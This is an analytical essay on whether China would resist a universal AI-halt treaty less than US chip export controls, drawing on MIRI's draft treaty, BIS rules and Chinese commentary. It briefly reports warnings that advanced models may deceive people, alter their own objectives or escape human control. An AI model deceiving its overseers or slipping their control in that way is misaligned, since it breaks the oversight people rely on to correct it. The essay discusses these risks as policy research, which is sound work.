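# Would Beijing resist universal AI safety rules less than containment?

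## The same pressure under two justifications

A halt agreement is a proposed treaty whose members would stop AI development beyond an agreed danger line and verify one another's compliance. No government has signed one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a detailed draft in November 2025. Any such treaty must deal with non-parties, the states that do not join. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the measures members could take against a state trying to build superintelligence. These measures are forms of coercion, in which one state threatens or imposes penalties to make another do what it otherwise would not.

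The United States already puts similar pressure on China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to Chinese buyers, citing national security. The Chinese government calls this containment, an effort to keep China weaker whatever it does. The proposition at issue is that Beijing would resist less if the pressure were justified by catastrophic risk and came with a credible way to join. This concerns how a government interprets and responds to pressure, which is a separate question from whether denying chips slows a rival's AI programme or spurs it on.

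An exporter might lack a licence to ship AI chips to a data centre in Shanghai for either of two reasons, and the data centre would go without the same chips in both cases. US officials might have refused the licence because the chips could help the Chinese military. Or China might have stayed out of a halt agreement whose members have agreed to send no chips to any state whose data centres inspectors cannot enter. In the second case, the exporter could ship the chips for permitted uses once China signed and let the inspectors in.

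It would be natural to say that only the justification has changed, but four things have:

1. The stated reason. One sender (the state applying the pressure) talks about protecting itself from the target, the other about protecting everyone from a technology.
2. Who applies the pressure. It may be a single rival, or a group that includes states with no particular quarrel with China.
3. Whether the rule binds the sender. A universal rule would stop dangerous training runs in Texas as well as in Shanghai. An export control leaves Texas alone.
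4. Whether compliance ends the pressure. Every coercive demand carries an implicit promise, which political scientists call assurance, that the target can make the pressure stop by doing as asked. A path to membership turns that promise into published conditions, with a member's rights at the end.

These four features can vary independently. Washington could justify its controls by catastrophic risk instead and change nothing else. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to the chip controls, describes the opposite shift, in which limits on computing power began among AI safety researchers as a guard against misuse by anyone, then narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a policy aimed at China. The essay also quotes supporters of the controls who hope that isolated adversaries will eventually take "the same bargain as the rest of the world", which would give a national-security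 policy at least the outline of a way for those adversaries to join. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading US AI companies, combines the two justifications. It asks for tighter controls so that democracies can hold a lead of 12 to 24 months over the Chinese Communist Party, and it argues that safety talks with China will go best if democracies have that lead. Beijing's objection to the present controls therefore doesn't, by itself, show which of the four features it objects to.

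Supporters of a halt expect to need pressure for reasons that have little to do with China in particular. MIRI argues that superintelligence is dangerous to every state wherever someone builds it, so one holdout can undo the restraint of all the others. Members of a halt also give up real benefits and fear falling behind whoever does not. Meanwhile, better algorithms and hardware keep making a dangerous training run easier. Chips are the obvious means of pressure because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines for the job. MIRI's own draft has the United States and China as its two founders, which would leave other states as the targets of pressure. The harder case, and the relevant one here, is a first group that forms without China.

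### US chip controls since October 2022

The controls require a company to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, before it sends China a chip on BIS's list of controlled goods. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first package on October 7, 2022. The package covered advanced chips, the tools for making them, and the help that Americans may give to certain Chinese chip plants. It also applied to some goods made outside the United States. The announcement named China throughout and tied the chips to Chinese weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. It did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape its makers' control.

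Later rules changed the performance thresholds and added Chinese firms to a blacklist, but controls have not tightened steadily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. After a summit with Xi Jinping in October 2025, President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

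BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. Sales of any such product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and American orders take priority. Nvidia's better Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that sellers had asked to ship to Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

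US policy changed direction again on November 19, 2026, when a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide more computing than roughly 570 chips at the top of the H200 class to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because Commerce thinks chips are being diverted from those countries. Gioino (2026) reported in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress after eleven hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

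The controls fall at the national-security end of all four differences. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening US national security. Washington wrote the controls alone, even where it later got allies to join, and they leave American companies free to train whatever they like. As for assurance, whether a company needs a licence often depends on where it is headquartered, which no safety practice can change. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance last May that this test applies to Chinese-owned firms wherever they operate. In the January rule, BIS wrote that its conditions should ensure that "the advanced computing capabilities of the destination country do not exceed" those of the United States in ways that harm US security. It is hard to see how a target could comply with a demand to stay behind, as it could with a demand to stop a particular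 activity. The H200 opening shows that the controls can be relaxed, but this happened after a summit and in return for a share of the revenue, without China having met any published condition.

### Four signs of backlash

Backlash means resistance that the pressure itself causes. An outside observer can look for hostile official statements, retaliation, refusal to join, and more state effort to do without whoever is applying the pressure.

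The words "itself causes" matter because some of this would happen anyway. Anthropic points out in its paper that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the first controls, so only the effort added since the controls began can count as a response to them. Similarly, a government that wants to build what a treaty forbids will refuse to join as firmly when invited as when threatened, so its refusal doesn't show that pressure caused it.

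The signs also don't always agree, as the H200 episode shows. By late 2025 the pressure had eased and Chinese firms wanted the chips, but Beijing held them back. In July 2026 it told companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy limited numbers if they applied and gave reasons, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received some chips in August, though *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) found that most of each firm's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up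 in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Anyone counting angry statements would have missed all of this. It also may not have been backlash. Beijing might have acted in much the same way to protect Chinese chipmakers from a strong competitor, or because it distrusted a supplier that had cut China off before.

There are general reasons for the signs of resistance to diverge. Statements are easy to make and may be meant for listeners at home. Retaliation also hurts the country that imposes it, and a government can trade it away in the next deal. The Cairo Review essay records Chinese bans on critical minerals by May 2025, which give Beijing leverage because it can also lift them. Beijing can also end a refusal to join by signing. But a domestic chip industry takes a decade of investment and work to build, and once it exists, no Chinese leader will close it because Washington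 has found a better reason for its controls. For a halt agreement, refusal to join and the growth of a domestic chip industry matter far more than hostile statements, which members could tolerate for years if China was quietly negotiating its entry.

### Who speaks for Beijing

Chinese officials, newspapers and professors all comment on AI and chips, but they are not equally authoritative, and foreign readers tend to quote whichever is most striking. Xi Jinping's words and formal government documents are the most authoritative, but they seldom address a particular foreign measure, so most of the evidence comes from lower-ranking sources.

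The foreign ministry states the government's position towards other countries. At regular briefings, its spokespeople answer many questions with stock phrases. A stock phrase shows little more than that the position has not changed, so a changed or missing phrase is more informative. A written statement in the ministry's name is more authoritative than a reply to a reporter.

The commerce ministry has comparable authority on a narrower subject. It administers China's own export controls, so its announcements are often the retaliation itself. When the two ministries differ in tone about a trade measure, the commerce ministry is the better guide to what China will do next.

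Party and state media come next, and they differ widely. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and its commentaries under certain house pen names express views that senior officials have cleared. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes both official texts and its own opinion pieces. *Global Times*, a tabloid published by *People's Daily*, is more strident and commits the government to much less, but it is quoted abroad much more than its standing deserves.

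The last group, which might be called licensed experts, consists of retired diplomats and scholars at state-linked universities and institutes who attend meetings abroad with official tolerance. They can suggest ideas that no ministry would publicly endorse, and Beijing can disown those ideas without consequence. Their remarks are evidence of what it is permissible to say in China but weak evidence of policy, though they sometimes give an early indication of it.

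Even the most authoritative speakers have an audience in mind. Anthropic observes in its paper that executives at Chinese AI labs openly complain of too few chips, while the people who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, probably hoping to influence Washington. Anthropic competes with those labs and lobbies for tighter controls, so it has its own reasons to read the record that way. Its caution about official statements still holds, and it applies equally to statements supporting global AI safety. Statements are most credible when the speaker gives something up to back them.

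### What would count for and against

The proposition is comparative, so it would hold even if Beijing denounced a universal rule, as long as Beijing resisted it less than it resists the chip controls. Nobody has tried the universal package on China, so the evidence has to be indirect: what Chinese officials have said about different kinds of AI rules, how China behaved when pressed to join other universal regimes, how other states responded to similar pressure, and experiments that vary the reason given for a measure while keeping the measure the same.

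The best evidence that Beijing would resist universal rules less than containment would be a case in which China defied a substantial burden imposed by a rival acting alone, but retaliated less against a comparable burden under a universal agreement it could join, or joined the agreement. A change of wording in a foreign ministry statement would be weaker evidence. Chinese praise for universal AI rules that place no burden on China would be hardly any evidence, since almost every government likes such rules.

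The clearest evidence against the proposition would be authoritative Chinese voices answering a safety-based call for restraint in the same language they use about the chip controls, especially if the call would also have bound American companies. Another sign against the proposition would be China pursuing self-reliance just as hard no matter what reasons and terms the country pressuring it offered.

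A third result would be easy to mistake for support. Beijing might resist less, but only where the rule also binds the country applying the pressure or where compliance ends the pressure, with the stated reason making no difference once those terms are fixed. The package would then have reduced resistance without any help from the talk of catastrophic risk, and negotiators would do better to work on the conditions of membership than on the preamble.

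## The case that universal rules would meet less resistance

Most advocates of a halt would rather have China inside the agreement than put pressure on it from outside. MIRI's technical governance team thinks the best way to deal with states that stay out is to "convert such states into parties". It would give states that join access to members' computing clusters for approved uses, and would help poorer countries with the costs. It would also penalize states that stay out, for instance by banning imports of their AI services. In their draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks, and they reserve sanctions for states that need a stronger push.

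Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, gave blunter advice on how to justify the pressure in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*: "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests." His reason was that everyone lives or dies together. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries, but he also wanted countries in the agreement to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside it, as Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported. The campaign group ControlAI gives milder advice in *How to Help*, suggesting that people ask every government how countries can make sure nobody builds superintelligence, instead of how to build it before a rival does.

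MIRI assumes in its plans that China will be a founder, so it doesn't explain why China, if left outside, would resist a universal rule less than containment. Much of the explanation comes from research on why states obey international rules.

### Why states obey rules that cost them

Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three reasons a state might obey a rule: it fears punishment, it calculates that obeying serves its interests, or it believes the rule is legitimate, meaning that states ought to obey it. That belief can come from what the rule requires, or from who made it and how.

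Hurd accepts that coercion secures compliance, but he draws on studies of large organisations to argue that it also breeds resentment and resistance, and that each use makes people less likely to comply unforced the next time. He would expect a system that relied on fear to spend heavily on surveillance and to see little compliance when no one was watching. That would be a serious weakness in a halt agreement, whose members worry most about a hidden training project. Legitimacy is harder to establish than coercion but easier to maintain. It can also develop later. Many governments that people now accept as legitimate began by force, so a rule that starts with penalties might still win acceptance.

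The legal scholar Thomas Franck was puzzled that states mostly obey rules that hardly anyone enforces, sometimes against their short-term interest, as he wrote in *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988). His *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* names four properties that make a rule seem more legitimate. Its text is clear (determinacy). Symbols mark its authority, as blue helmets do for UN peacekeepers. It treats like cases alike (coherence). And it follows the deeper rules by which states make law, including the rule that only a state's consent can limit its sovereignty.

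Christian Reus-Smit objects that accounts of this kind ultimately rely on the legitimacy of the whole legal system, which they can't explain. This matters here because Beijing might think a treaty is well made and still distrust the legal system it belongs to.

### A rule that does not single China out

A Chinese leader who gives in to a demand aimed only at China accepts a rival's right to set China's limits. More demands may follow, and critics at home can call the concession weakness. Accepting a limit that already binds Washington is less humiliating. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would bar every member from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. It would give China, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, a reserved seat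 on a 15-member executive council. Each member would have one vote, so either Beijing or Washington could be outvoted.

Franck borrows an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that suggests why a government that dislikes a limit might still care whether it applies equally. Dworkin imagines that he opposes strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay for accidents that were not their fault. He would still rather the law impose it on the makers of both cars and washing machines than on only one of them. Similarly, Beijing could prefer no limit on AI training but object less to a limit on everyone than to a limit on China alone.

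A clear numerical limit should also reduce Beijing's resistance, because a count of operations is the same in Texas and Shanghai, whereas Washington has changed its chip thresholds several times since 2022. The book's draft weakens this advantage by letting the head of the new agency change the limit immediately, for 30 days, before the council approves the change, so Beijing would care who held that job.

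If equal treatment matters this much to Beijing, its complaints should shift to the threshold, the council seats and the inspectors. Officials would also demand proof that American labs had stopped, send negotiators, and retaliate less than they have against similarly burdensome US controls. The prediction fails if they call a rule containment even though it would plainly stop American labs as well. Two publications hint that Beijing might be open to universal rules. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, reads Beijing as wanting an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, from a university security institute in Beijing, warns against AI governance that serves as a tool of containment, which implies that some governance would not.

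### Compliance as responsible conduct

Joining would force Chinese leaders to close training projects, move large clusters of chips to declared sites, admit foreign inspectors and then explain all this at home. They would have no flattering explanation if the coalition's stated reason were American security, but if it were a danger to everyone, they could say China was acting as the responsible power the government already claims it is. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to a Shanghai AI conference in July, Xi (2026) called China "a responsible major country" that supplies public goods in AI, and urged better measures to "forestall loss of control". In September a foreign ministry spokesman called China's attitude to AI governance "constructive and responsible", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive,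 responsible attitude* (2026).

Governments lose nothing by using such phrases, but they sometimes accept a loss to avoid looking absurd. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. Washington had reserved the right to withhold from the court any matter it judged domestic, and Franck thinks that invoking this right would have ended the case. Washington's lawyers never invoked it, since nobody could seriously call mines in Nicaraguan harbours a domestic matter. They relied on arguments the judges could reject, and they lost. Washington then ignored the judgment, so its wish to look lawful had limits.

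A Chinese government that cared about its reputation in this way would present joining as its own decision, not a concession, and perhaps as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. It might impose limits on Chinese labs first, so that the treaty appeared to follow Chinese policy. While it stayed outside, it would make excuses, for instance that its labs were already below the danger line. Hurd suggests studying such excuses to measure a rule's authority, because a government that saw no authority in the rule would have little reason to make them. He also warns that leaders give biased accounts of their own motives. Binding limits on Chinese labs would therefore be much better evidence than speeches that Beijing cared about its reputation, and open pride in defying the rule would be evidence that it did not.

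### An argument for Chinese scientists and officials

Some prominent Chinese scientists fear that AI will escape human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, has warned of "existential risks" and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. His colleague Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026, Zeng said at a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

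When pressure comes in the name of US security, people in Beijing with these views seem to be arguing Washington's case if they call for restraint, and opponents can dismiss the danger as a pretext. Under a universal rule, the same people could argue from China's own survival and point out that American labs had stopped too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, makes a similar argument about national leaders. It argues that leaders who expect that they and their children would otherwise die will keep a treaty sincerely and help enforce it.

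MIRI has an interest in finding promising signals, and its memo leans toward favorable quotations. One quotation from Xi's July speech stops right before the sentence in which he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. None of the officials in the memo offers to halt any Chinese AI training. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Beijing nor Washington was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop.

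A better argument should first influence the licensed experts, who would cite loss of control as a reason for China itself to hold back. Ministries would later repeat the point, and eventually some Chinese safety body would get the power to stop a lab's training run. Tighter American controls should instead make the experts quieter. If the experts keep warning for years but official policy and the labs' plans don't change, the new argument has not helped them.

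### Fewer reasons for third countries to side with China

Third countries can sell China what the coalition withholds and vote with China at the United Nations. The American controls give them some reason to do so, since Washington wrote the rules alone and left its own companies free. A halt that also bound the United States would be harder to portray as an American project. Under MIRI's plan, poorer members would also get technical assistance, and a country that supplied a holdout would be adding to a danger it shared.

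Franck describes how states put aside their differences to support diplomatic immunity. In 1979 Iran's revolutionary government encouraged the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Iran had a grievance because the embassy had earlier helped the Shah's secret police, but neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice was willing to consider it. The Council voted unanimously, with the Soviet Union and China joining the United States. Every government has diplomats abroad to protect. Hurd treats this kind of help from other powers as a possible sign that they accept a rule as legitimate. But diplomatic immunity was also very old, and Franck thinks that age itself gives a rule weight, which a limit on computing would lack.

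China would also compete for these countries' support. In his July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and AI centres with the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and four other blocs. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while holding its first AI dialogue with Washington.

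If universal rules do deprive China of allies, we should see fewer governments join its protests and more enforce the restrictions on their own exporters. Beijing would probably make other governments bigger offers at first and seek terms for joining the treaty later. It would be evidence against this view if governments accepted Chinese training places and models but declined to enforce the treaty.

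Whether third countries support a universal rule and whether Beijing feels singled out by it depend mostly on whether the rule binds American labs, almost regardless of the reason the coalition gives for it. Citing catastrophic risk matters more for what Chinese leaders can say about the rule at home and what worried scientists can say to those leaders.

### Universal wording, unequal effect

A rule that is the same for every state can still fall hardest on the state that is behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If a halt took effect with that gap in place, new training above the limit would stop everywhere, but companies could keep using many of their existing models. A lead that Chinese labs might have closed in six months would then last as long as the treaty, which its designers think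 could be decades.

The leading state would also have a motive to draft the rule that way. Hurd argued in a 2017 book that law permits as well as forbids, and that states push for laws that allow what they want to do. So Washington might well prefer a danger line just above its own best model.

The limit in MIRI's draft is much stricter than that. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow, so labs in both countries would have to stop. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This is a fair answer to the charge that Americans would write the rule to spare themselves, though American companies would still own the better models they had already built.

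Franck argues that a fair rule must distribute benefits and burdens justly as well as be legitimate, and he gives an example of how to repair an unjust distribution. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 required members to give all their trading partners the same terms. Applied strictly, this would have harmed some fifty less developed members, so the agreement later allowed richer countries to grant temporary preferences. A halt agreement could make similar concessions to whoever was behind, such as extra chips for permitted uses or access to the leader's models. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that copying a frontier model costs almost nothing. It doubts that either country would trust the other not to hide a better model. Inspectors could watch for new training, but they would have trouble finding a model that a lab had finished before the treaty and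 hidden.

ControlAI argues that being behind is not a disadvantage, because the first country to build superintelligence would only be the first to cause a catastrophe. A government that believed this would lose little by giving up the race, but one that doubted it would expect giving up to leave China permanently in second place. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, expresses a related fear that if only the United States and China controlled a superintelligence, this would limit "the means of invention itself", whereas nuclear nonproliferation limited the means of destruction.

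The unequal effect of universal rules would matter most to the leaders least convinced of the danger, whom the coalition would most need to persuade. Beijing's response to concessions would still help show why it was complaining. If it asked for chips or model access and signed once it had them, it was bargaining over its share of the burden. If it met every concession with another demand, its complaint about fairness was probably a cover for refusal.

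## The case that Beijing would still see containment

In September 2026 Chinese commentators could judge a call for restraint based on catastrophic risk. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also asked Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

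Chinese officials dismissed the call as fearmongering, and analysts interviewed by state media gave their reasons. Together, those reasons amount to the view that Beijing judges pressure by its effect on China and by who applies it, so a safety justification changes little and may make matters worse. Amodei's essay is a poor test of how Beijing would respond to universal rules, because he combined the safety argument with controls that Beijing already calls containment. But if a first group of states formed without China, it would also withhold chips while citing safety, so its members would face the same objections.

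### Slowing everyone but yourself

In Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), a Global Times report, the telecoms commentator Ma Jihua said that companies that are ahead, but finding it harder to stay there, want everyone else to slow down. He expected no American company to slow down itself: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a senior researcher at the China Association of International Trade, thought the companies had spent huge sums without gaining an overwhelming edge, and that talk of runaway AI gave them a face-saving excuse.

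Ma and Li would need different evidence to change their minds. If inspectors confirmed that American labs had stopped, Ma would be wrong, but Li might still be right, because a company that can't win an expensive race has good reason to want a treaty that ends it, even one that binds the company too.

There is already some evidence against Ma's view. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Two days later, senior Chinese AI advisers at a forum in Hong Kong still rejected the call to slow down. This is only weak evidence that restraint by the sender doesn't win over Chinese opinion, because each company had chosen its own delay and could end it at will,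 unlike a limit set by a treaty with inspectors.

### Cooperation and restriction at once

Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei contradicted himself by conceding that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation while seeking to deny China chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, complained that Amodei's essay put AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into one framework. He added that a company gains when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, because governments then treat the company as strategic infrastructure and investors value it more highly. Both spoke to Global Times for an article reprinted on the *People's Daily* website as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial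 interests* (2026).

Anthropic's statements and actions give the suspicion a basis. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also noted that Anthropic had barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. By early 2026 Beijing regarded Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article.

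Once a sender has that reputation, even acting against its own interests may not help. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and lost its federal contracts. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai still described the refusals as part of a "safety narrative" and of the company's brand. But the refusals did not benefit China, so Chinese readers had little reason to credit Anthropic for them. If Anthropic stopped its own frontier training, that would be a different kind of sacrifice.

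Xiang's objection seems the easiest to meet, because a halt agreement would lift the restrictions once China joined. Until then, though, its members would still be asking China to cooperate while denying it chips, which is what he complains about. Whether they could satisfy him in the meantime depends on which part of Amodei's plan he objected to. A coalition that had stopped its own labs could truthfully say it was not trying to widen the lead, but no change of purpose would satisfy him if his objection was to the denial of chips.

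In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy divided US-China dealings on AI into competition and shared risks. The shared risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control over AI agents, and for these he wanted regular contacts and agreed rules on which incidents to report. Sun clearly doesn't think every American safety concern is a trick, but he put chips and export controls under competition. A coalition that denied chips to enforce a safety rule would mix two subjects that he keeps separate.

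### Distrust among Chinese engineers

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hardening attitude among Chinese AI engineers, who might seem a more receptive audience because they read American research and know American researchers. Its main evidence is a personal blog post published on September 13 by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. He imagines one future in which everybody shares in the abundance and another in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He thinks a world in which Anthropic held the most advanced AI forever would be an example of the second, and he compares the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies did.

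The post spread widely, and several prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered it sympathetically. Commenters on sites where Chinese technologists gather called Amodei's warnings alarmist and Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang concludes that the Chinese group with the closest American contacts is starting to believe that anti-Chinese ideology is the Americans' only motive. Her evidence is one post, the replies to it and her own conversations, so it can't show how many engineers agree.

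Liu's post contains arguments both for and against a universal halt. He says he keeps working because if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. A universal halt would remove that reason. But if it took effect while Anthropic had the best model, Anthropic would keep that model indefinitely, which is what he fears most. Broad access to the leading models might ease that fear, but American restraint wouldn't.

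Political analysts in Beijing are distrustful in a different way, according to Zhang. They search company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive behind American warnings, and they underrate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Their approach makes some sense, because a company might call for a slowdown whether it feared catastrophe or losing its lead, and nobody can tell which from the call alone. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will naturally conclude that the company fears losing its lead.

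China's leaders seem to doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, says in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Americans fit each new AI incident into a story about approaching superhuman machines, while Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Officials who trust those remedies would see catastrophic risk as a weak reason to stop, no matter who else had stopped. No American sacrifice would change that, and probably only evidence about the danger itself could reduce their doubt.

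### Development as a right

Beijing would have other objections even if it believed the Americans were sincere. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared development an inalienable human right, with only the United States voting against. Beijing has relied on this idea ever since, and its 2023 initiative on AI governance asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. On this view, a limit on AI deprives every country of something it is entitled to, and the countries that have so far developed and used AI least lose the most.

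Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

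An equal freeze preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, so its start date can decide who keeps the advantage. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test and improves by 10 points a year, while the follower's scores 97 and improves by 13. After two years the follower would lead by 123 to 120. A freeze today would keep the follower 3 points behind for as long as the treaty lasted, while a freeze in two years would keep it 3 points ahead. A government that expects to overtake its rival therefore has reason to delay a freeze, and the rival has reason to hurry it. Ma's suspicion would therefore still apply without any hypocrisy, even if every American lab stopped.

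A freeze on training new models would leave China slightly behind the United States in model quality and further behind in computing power. Global Times cites the Stanford AI Index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Thompson describes China as significantly behind in computing power and data centres. Existing data centres would keep running under a limit on new training, so the United States could run many more copies of roughly equal models. To address this disadvantage, a treaty would have to share out chips as well as stop training.

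The appeal to development is weaker against a limit on frontier AI than against a general slowdown. Beijing's plan for spreading AI through the economy aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lee (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Factories and hospitals could do much of that with existing models. Even Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives, which are among the systems that advocates of a halt fear most. He and those advocates would still disagree about whether anyone can recognize such a system before building it. At the same forum, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

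### One word for safety and security

The proposition contrasts a safety justification with a security one, but Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both. It covers protection from accidents, crime, foreign enemies and threats to the regime. Lee argues that frontier AI risk, public safety and regime security are therefore less distinct in China than in American debate.

Lee takes her clearest example from a September essay on the *anquan* risks of AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing development. Lee also asks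 whose control Xi has in mind when he says that AI must stay under human control.

An official who reads about AI *anquan* in a foreign proposal may therefore think first of censorship and spies. If the proposal also sends foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, he may consider it a threat to *anquan*, and an American halt would not address that concern.

The ambiguity is still manageable, because Chinese writers can name a particular danger when they want to. The Chinese government's framework for AI governance lists loss of control among the risks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that asked Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Negotiators could avoid the broad word by describing the kind of training run the rules would forbid.

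Universal rules would meet more resistance from the officials who speak of containment. Lee finds that the Chinese scientists and agencies most concerned with frontier risk have far less authority than the bureaucracies responsible for state security and industry. The security ministry would examine any inspection clause, and industrial planners would examine any limit on computing. Neither would have much reason to care how sincerely the coalition feared a catastrophe.

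### The American version

American sceptics also expect Beijing to resist, but for a different reason. They think China intends to build the most powerful AI it can and would refuse any demand to stop, even one it recognised as being about safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

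If the sceptics are right, a Chinese refusal would not be backlash, and reframing the demand would not change it. Rewording a demand is easy, but the universal version would also require American labs to stop, and the sceptics see no point in that when they don't expect Beijing to sign.

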